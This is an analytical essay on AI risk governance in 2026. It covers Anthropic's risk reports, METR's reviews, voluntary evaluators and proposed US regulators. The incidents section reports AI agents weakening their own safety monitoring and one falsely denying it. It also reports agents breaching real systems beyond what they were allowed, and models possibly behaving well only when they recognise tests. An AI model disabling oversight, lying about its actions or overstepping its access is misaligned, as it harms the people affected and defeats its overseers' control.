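The argument is structured as a safety case with eight main claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause trouble, the way it trained these models, and tests of the finished models. It judges that each reason alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them.

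These four arguments are open to common-cause failure too. Suppose each has a one-in-five chance of being mistaken. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is:

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{625}$$

But a model that could recognise tests might behave well in all of them, which would undermine several arguments at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a single flaw defeats all four arguments, the chance that they all fail is at least 1 in 20. In the report's limitations, Anthropic says its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

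*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk was low. The reviewers, working for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

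This is a bit like approving a dam because its reservoir is half empty. The approval may be correct for now, but it will not stay correct as the water rises, and it is little evidence that the dam is strong.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

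An organization can be over-confident and still be right, as the AEC was about emergency cooling in 1971. According to METR, Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but its argument did not establish it. Anthropic had raised its risk rating to reflect uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

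An earlier METR review had a similar result. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed in May, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, and it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Small surveys are weak evidence even when the answers are counted correctly. If twenty employees all answer "no", as many as one in seven of their colleagues could still think otherwise.

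The August report also covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Publicly, the company wrote that the effect was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

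A single estimate of 1.97 cannot show a pattern, unlike the many pollution readings just below the limit in Gujarat. The fault was leaving the doubt out of the public version, much as TEPCO published a containment-failure figure without its tsunami estimates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

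### Incidents that the companies published

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing and running software. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

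Outsiders sometimes learn of AI incidents late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

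Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during tests of their hacking skills. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff found a fourth case. Their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed some tests with internet access, which they came across in August while gathering transcripts to send to METR. Preparing for an outside check therefore led staff to the incident before the evaluators had read anything.

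Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found nothing else as serious. But the search looked for only one kind of problem, and a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may share their blind spots.

Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). It later backed away from this explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

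The second account is better supported. A misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet but not what they did there. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the model internet access. The model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The letter to Congress resembled the first Soviet account of Chernobyl, which blamed the operators and left out the role of the control rods, although Anthropic corrected itself within three months.

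These disclosures count against the charge of over-confidence. Japanese officials avoided safety improvements that might suggest their reactors had been unsafe, whereas AI companies warn that their products could cause a catastrophe. The August report also revealed embarrassing facts. Those listed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report* include an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. The Next Web highlighted 133 million contractor conversations that ran without filters against biological weapons.

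A company can fear AI in general and still trust its own safeguards too much. The number of incidents a company publishes also depends on how hard it looks for them. If a rival to OpenAI publishes none, its agents may be safer, or it may not have looked.

Some employees express less confidence than their employers do in their reports. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have reportedly had trouble containing or controlling such models in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

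The August rating described the models of July, so these doubts do not contradict it. Holding back a model that staff distrust is more cautious than NASA's managers' response to the *Challenger* engineers' warning. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If the companies omit these concerns from their next risk reports, or mention them without addressing them, that would be better evidence of over-confidence than the concerns themselves.

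A firmer verdict would require claims that somebody could prove wrong. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught a model to pass them. WASH-1400 at least gave a core-melt rate that later researchers could compare with the record, whereas a description of AI risk as "low" includes no such number.

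### Evaluators who work at the company's invitation

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team much the same access as its own employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should own no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their findings. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the misalignment review, which METR had agreed to under older terms, but it removed nothing.

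METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic, which kept the right to redact confidential information, had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other AI developers. That is believable, since details of faster research methods would help a competitor, but outsiders cannot tell whether the redactions also spared the company embarrassment.

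Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that such an arrangement could not work. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at those companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

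Any of these ties could bias METR without anyone intending it, as in Moore and colleagues' experiments. METR's reviews have harshly criticized Anthropic's reasoning, which one would not expect from evaluators afraid of losing access. But all three reviews agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, where bias would do the most damage. Anthropic also works with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. It could give one of them the same private evidence, without METR's conclusions, and see whether that evaluator reaches the same rating.

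Another weakness of voluntary checks is that the companies with the most to hide can stay out. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but participation was voluntary.

Gyges is right that "regulatory capture" is the wrong term for METR's relationship with Anthropic, because METR was never a regulator. It is still unclear who the regulator is.

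### Who could stop an American model in December 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

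The framework's criteria are hard to examine. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A company whose model is restricted under export controls may not know how it could have avoided the restriction, whereas a nuclear applicant can read the NRC's rules and contest how the staff apply them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three major proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators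 inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

| Who checks | What they can examine | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic's internal evidence, while the company allows it | Nothing, though it can publish its conclusions |
| The government, under the voluntary framework | Advanced models up to 30 days before release | Nothing without the company's consent |
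| The Commerce Department, using export controls | Unclear | Two Anthropic models, for 19 days in June 2026 |
| The regulator proposed in Congress | Results of official evaluations | Dangerous models, if a bill passes |

The proposed AI regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business, much as Japan's old nuclear regulator sat in the trade ministry. The FAA's record suggests that a regulator tied to promoting industry need not write lax rules, but an AI regulator would start without the decades of crash investigations that have helped the FAA correct its mistakes.

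### What is known about influence

The best-known study of capture in American AI policy dates from before this system existed. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. The experts mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. They described these channels of influence:

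| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Cultural capture through companies' high status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures are the number of experts who mentioned each channel, not the number of cases in which it changed a policy. Fifteen people who follow the same debates may all mention agenda-setting because they have read the same articles. The study is useful as a list of places to look for capture.

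In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the evidence cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies overwhelm agencies with technical material, so business comments should have contained more of it than other comments. But for comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and legal sources. The researchers concluded that there was little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

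The word "alone" matters because comments are the most public way to influence an agency, and a company that can meet officials privately may have little need for heavily footnoted comments. Adjusting for length also removes part of what worried Wagner, since volume is one way to overwhelm staff. The study also measured the comments agencies received, not what agencies did with them. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

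OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023, TechCrunch reported in January 2025. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million between those years. The companies had different aims, and these figures do not show which of them succeeded.

People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, joined Anthropic in 2025. But the institute had no power to block a model, so its director had much less opportunity to be lenient toward a future employer than a nuclear licensing official would. So far, few American officials have had the power to make binding decisions about AI models, so a study of job moves would have little to measure.

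### One accusation with two opposite meanings

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

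Sacks used "regulatory capture" in nearly the opposite sense to the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. The experts feared that companies would weaken the rules, while Sacks objected to a company asking for them. Both uses have scholarly precedent. Stigler's theory mostly concerned the kind Sacks described, and Carpenter and Moss call the kind the experts feared "corrosive capture".

Safety rules can favour large companies. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.25 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know little about AI will turn to dominant, self-interested companies for expertise, and so may expose the public to capture while trying to protect it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025)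 adds that groups other than AI companies would also try to influence a central regulator. Lawyers, universities, health-care companies and others whose work AI threatens might use it to protect themselves.

Anthropic has also faced the opposite accusation. A draft bill it had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the bill seemed to make it extremely hard for the government to block a company's systems. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but defended its overall record, including its support for SB 53, California's AI safety law.

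Carpenter and Moss's test of public interest, policy shift and industry intent leads to a similar conclusion about both accusations. The leaked draft bill is good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, better than investigators usually have. Whether overriding state laws would harm the public depends on whether the federal rules replacing them would be stronger, which people dispute. The bill is evidence of attempted influence, but the attempt has so far failed to shift policy, since none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

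Sacks's accusation has less support. He would have to show that the public would be better off without the tests and the waiting period, and that Anthropic wanted them because they would hurt rivals. The plan is aimed at the leading companies, so it might not burden a small start-up. If every American company had to wait 90 days, their ranking would stay roughly the same, while foreign competitors that did not have to wait would catch up. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's main rivals, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. That makes a scheme against those two unlikely, though the leading companies could still benefit together from rules that newcomers find hard to meet.

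Motive alone cannot settle either case. Amodei noted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every costly safety measure on his list. Positions on policy details that affect competitors but not safety would be more useful evidence. For example, if Anthropic lobbied against an exemption for developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous, Sacks's reading would become much more plausible.

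The government's conduct does not fit either version well. A Commerce Department captured by the leading AI companies would hardly have made one of them withdraw its best models. It might have done so to please a rival, but OpenAI also had to limit a release. As with the NRC, political control seems a better description than capture by industry. Secrecy around the framework makes it difficult to rule out any explanation, because outsiders cannot compare how officials treated different companies.

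### Capture before there is an agency

An industry can influence the law that creates an agency, although strictly the agency itself cannot be captured before it exists, because it has made no decisions that could be biased. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers the content of laws as well as how officials apply them. In Stigler's account too, companies bargain with the politicians who write the rules, so the deal may be complete before the regulator hires anyone.

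An agency's design can weaken its oversight from the start. Congress built the AEC's conflict of interest into the 1954 law, before the agency had reviewed any commercial reactors. The equivalent choices for AI are whether the new agency can demand internal evidence or must accept what companies publish, who must prove what before a release, and whether the agency has the budget to run its own tests. If all three were settled in a company's favor, it would have little need to influence the agency later.

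AI companies are already shaping what a new regulator would know, because it would probably start from their risk reports and the thresholds in them. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research between its last two reports. It may have had good technical reasons, but an official who started from the new threshold would be adopting the company's own judgement about acceptable risk. Japan's old nuclear regulators relied on operators' judgement in much the same way.

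An AI regulator's first staff would probably come from the AI companies or from evaluators such as METR, where most people who understand the strongest models work. They would bring a shared sense of which failures are credible. That kind of shared outlook mostly made nuclear regulators too trusting, but it might have the opposite effect in AI, since some of the people most worried about the newest models are building them.
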